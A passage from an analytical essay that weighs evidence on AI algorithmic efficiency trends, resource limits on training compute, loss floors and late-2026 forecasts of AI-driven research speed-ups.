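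A later comparison, which Ho and colleagues summarise, found much slower progress. Between about 2001 and 2020, better algorithms made solvers 50 times faster on mixed-integer problems, a doubling roughly every 40 months, and nine times faster on ordinary linear programming. The difference is not clear evidence of a slowdown, because the two periods overlap by about a decade and the tests were different. The largest advance was in problems that the old solvers could not handle. In one recent benchmark, 62% of the problems had once taken more than a day and now took 104 seconds on average. A ratio of solving times, like the ImageNet retraining series, leaves out results that the old method never reached.

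A third group directly compared two decades of software and hardware progress on logic problems. They ran 2019 solvers on computers from around 1999, and early-2000s solvers on 2019 computers. The two combinations solved similar numbers of problems, so software had contributed about as much as hardware.

Katja Grace's 2013 review covered six fields: logic problems, game playing, factoring of large numbers, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. Progress was mostly incremental and fairly smooth from year to year, and gains from algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware. If hardware performance doubles every two years and the gains are compared on a logarithmic scale, algorithms contribute a doubling every two to four years, close to what Cotra assumed. Grace warned that these figures were probably optimistic, because people notice and measure the problems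 that are improving fastest.

Sherry and Thompson (2021) avoided much of this selection by collecting algorithms from 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, the study's main finding was that about half of all algorithm families (the known methods for a given problem) had improved little or not at all. The rest typically improved as fast as Moore's law or faster, at least on moderately large problems.

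AI already belongs to the half of families that improve, so the stagnant families do not make an imminent halt likely. But they do show that software cannot be expected to improve steadily. The solver trend shows that fast progress can last for two decades, but AI may already have gone as far. At one doubling every eight months, AI efficiency doubled 21 times between 2012 and 2026, while the solvers doubled their speed about 19 times in 21 years. If each doubling makes the next one harder, the number of doublings is a better guide to how far along a trend is than the number of years.

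### What continued growth would need

If the compute used in the largest training runs keeps growing fivefold a year, spending, power and training text have to grow too. The next table assumes that chips perform 1.4 times as many operations per dollar and per watt each year, and that training text grows with the square root of compute, which is optimal under the Chinchilla scaling law.

| Resource for the largest run | Growth per year | After three years | After five years |
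|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 5× | 125× | 3,100× |
| Money and power | 3.6× | 46× | 580× |
| Training text | 2.2× | 11× | 56× |

Money would run short fairly soon. If a training run costs $1 billion today, its successor would cost $46 billion in three years and $580 billion in five. For comparison, the largest cloud companies together expected to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026, and most of that capacity was not for training. Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic has been growing faster than 3.6-fold a year and could pay for a few more years of growth, but only if it keeps rising at that pace.

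Power demand grows by the same factor under these assumptions. A run that draws 500 megawatts would need about 23 gigawatts three years later, the output of roughly 20 large nuclear reactors. Companies can spread a run over several sites, but the power plants and grid connections still take years to build.

The world's stock of AI chips has grown about threefold a year, and OpenAI controls roughly a tenth of it. If the company put all of its chips into one training run and the run then grew fivefold a year, it would need every AI chip in the world within about three and a half to five and a half years. Longer runs and less precise arithmetic could delay this. Memory is a separate limit. A large model runs quickly only if it fits in the memory of closely linked chips, so a memory shortage can make a larger model impractical even when there is enough compute to train it.

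Text may run out sooner. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-72B on 18 trillion tokens in 2024. If training datasets keep growing 2.2-fold a year, the largest runs would need 300 trillion tokens by about 2028, which is a common rough estimate of all usable public text. Running out would not necessarily stop growth, because developers can repeat text or generate more with other models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) names data and energy as the two bottlenecks that could plausibly slow progress before 2030.

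All of these resources limit training compute directly, but they could also slow efficiency gains. Companies would have less compute for experiments, and improvements whose benefit grows with scale would stop adding to the trend. A shortage of better data might slow the gains more. In the experiments by Patel and Han, newer data reduced the compute needed 12-fold in six years, while newer model recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. If the data had stopped improving, the recipes alone would have halved the compute only about every 38 months. Newer data and recipes together reduced it about 15-fold, halving it about every 18 months. The combined reduction was smaller than the 44-fold that multiplying the two would give because their gains overlap.

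### The floor under loss and the limit on efficiency

Loss cannot fall at a constant rate for long. At the rate of 0.156 a year that Cotra and Denain calculated for 2026, OpenAI's loss would go from 0.76 to zero in less than five years, which would mean predicting every token of its code with certainty. The lowest achievable loss is above zero, but nobody knows by how much. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists this unknown minimum among four problems that OpenAI acknowledged in its proposal for limits on loss.

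The position of the floor greatly changes how much effective compute the next improvement needs. The scaling law gives the factor needed to lower the loss from 0.76 to 0.70 as

((0.76 − E)/(0.70 − E))^(1/a)

where E is the floor and a is the scaling exponent. With an exponent of 0.08, the results are:

| Floor | Growth in effective compute needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8× |
| 0.50 | 27× |
| 0.60 | 360× |
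| 0.65 | 19,000× |

A fit to real data would probably pair a higher floor with a larger exponent, which would reduce these differences. Still, a forecaster who ignores the floor could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. Efficiency could keep improving at the same rate near the floor, since new methods could reach a given loss with less compute.

Efficiency must also have a limit, but it may still be far away. Magic matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's loss with around half of GPT-3's pretraining compute, at a cost of about $0.5 million. DeepSeek's methods were therefore at least 50 times less efficient than was possible, and nothing suggests that Magic has reached the limit.

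Extending a fast trend by several years makes its limit easier to see. Qwen2.5-72B took 7.8 × 10^24 operations to train. Seven years of tenfold annual gains would reduce the operations needed to match it to 7.8 × 10^17. If the reduction came equally from parameters and text, a model with 23 million parameters, less than a fifth the size of the smallest GPT-2, trained on 5.7 billion tokens would have to match one with 72 billion parameters trained on 18 trillion tokens. At threefold a year, the same reduction would take almost 15 years.

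Ho and colleagues warn that their results offer no compelling evidence that modern methods can make extremely small models match much larger ones. When they plotted the model sizes and datasets needed to match GPT-2 and Chinchilla, they stopped the curves at a factor of 1,000 from the real models because they did not trust the formula beyond that. Similarly, Erdil and Besiroglu point out that the image formula can make predictions for networks that use fewer than one operation per photograph, which is impossible.

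### Forecasts made in late 2026

In the post that released OpenAI's loss record, Pachocki also suggested that AI's rush of results in mathematics could "conceivably" be followed by a "similar avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" as soon as 2027, according to overfeed.news. This is a weak prediction, but it depends on a strong assumption, that AI can find better training methods as readily as it finds proofs. A computer can check a proof with little computation, but testing a training method takes experiments. An avalanche would therefore need either a lot of spare compute or small experiments that reliably predict the results of large ones.

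Pachocki's expectation of transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 also assumes that loss predicts which abilities will appear. Little past evidence supports this assumption. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, made a firmer forecast on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

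Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, and METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, so they use an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.7. Making staff 1.7 times as productive would have a smaller effect. If research inputs depend equally on labour and compute, as in the square-root example of the previous section, and compute does not change, a speed-up of 1.7 would require about 2.9 times as much labour.

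They then used several methods to turn the speed-up into a date:

| Method | Predicted date | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Extend AI's skill at choosing experiments in a straight line | July or September 2027 | The faster recent pace continues |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 | The reported speed-up grows exponentially |
| Extend the levels of automation in Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 | Automation continues at its recent rate |
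| Extend the research speed-up gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 | Each point keeps adding more than the last |
| Tom Davidson's simple model | During 2027 | A software intelligence explosion occurs |
| The group's full model, restricted to match METR's estimate | February 2027 | Automation keeps speeding up research |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks because several of the methods rely on the same reports from one company over about a year. By the same calculation, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall speed-up gives an AI-driven factor of 1.2 to 2.4. Lifland and colleagues also considered a version of the full model in which AI had already sped up progress 1.2-fold in May. If the low end of the 1.2 to 2.4 range is right, the AI-driven speed-up has not changed since then.

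The group's own forecasts also show how quickly such extrapolations can fail. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had barely changed and that they felt somewhat more confident. Their favourite method measured the factor by which AI sped up software engineers, subtracted one, and assumed that the result would keep doubling at a steady rate, so a 1.5-fold speed-up would become 2-fold after one doubling and 3-fold after two. Even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress by November.

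When METR's estimate came out, they kept the model and selected the simulated futures that matched the estimate. That is a reasonable way to update if the estimate is right. But the model had given that result such low odds that there is also reason to doubt the estimate, the model or both.

The November forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and that assumption may already be failing. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), citing Ars Technica, reports that by 1 December Anthropic had delayed training its next model and imposed a 14-day waiting period on AI self-improvement. A two-week delay would barely change a forecast for 2027, but a long delay at several companies would change it more.

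People who expect slower change also rely on assumptions about the trends. Bengio and colleagues consider a slowdown, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration all plausible before 2030. A slowdown would require data or energy to run short before better methods could compensate. Anson Ho's doubts about a software intelligence explosion depend on the assumption that the most valuable improvements need ever-larger training runs. If that is right, efficiency gains should slow within a year or two after training budgets level off, even at companies that keep adding AI researchers.
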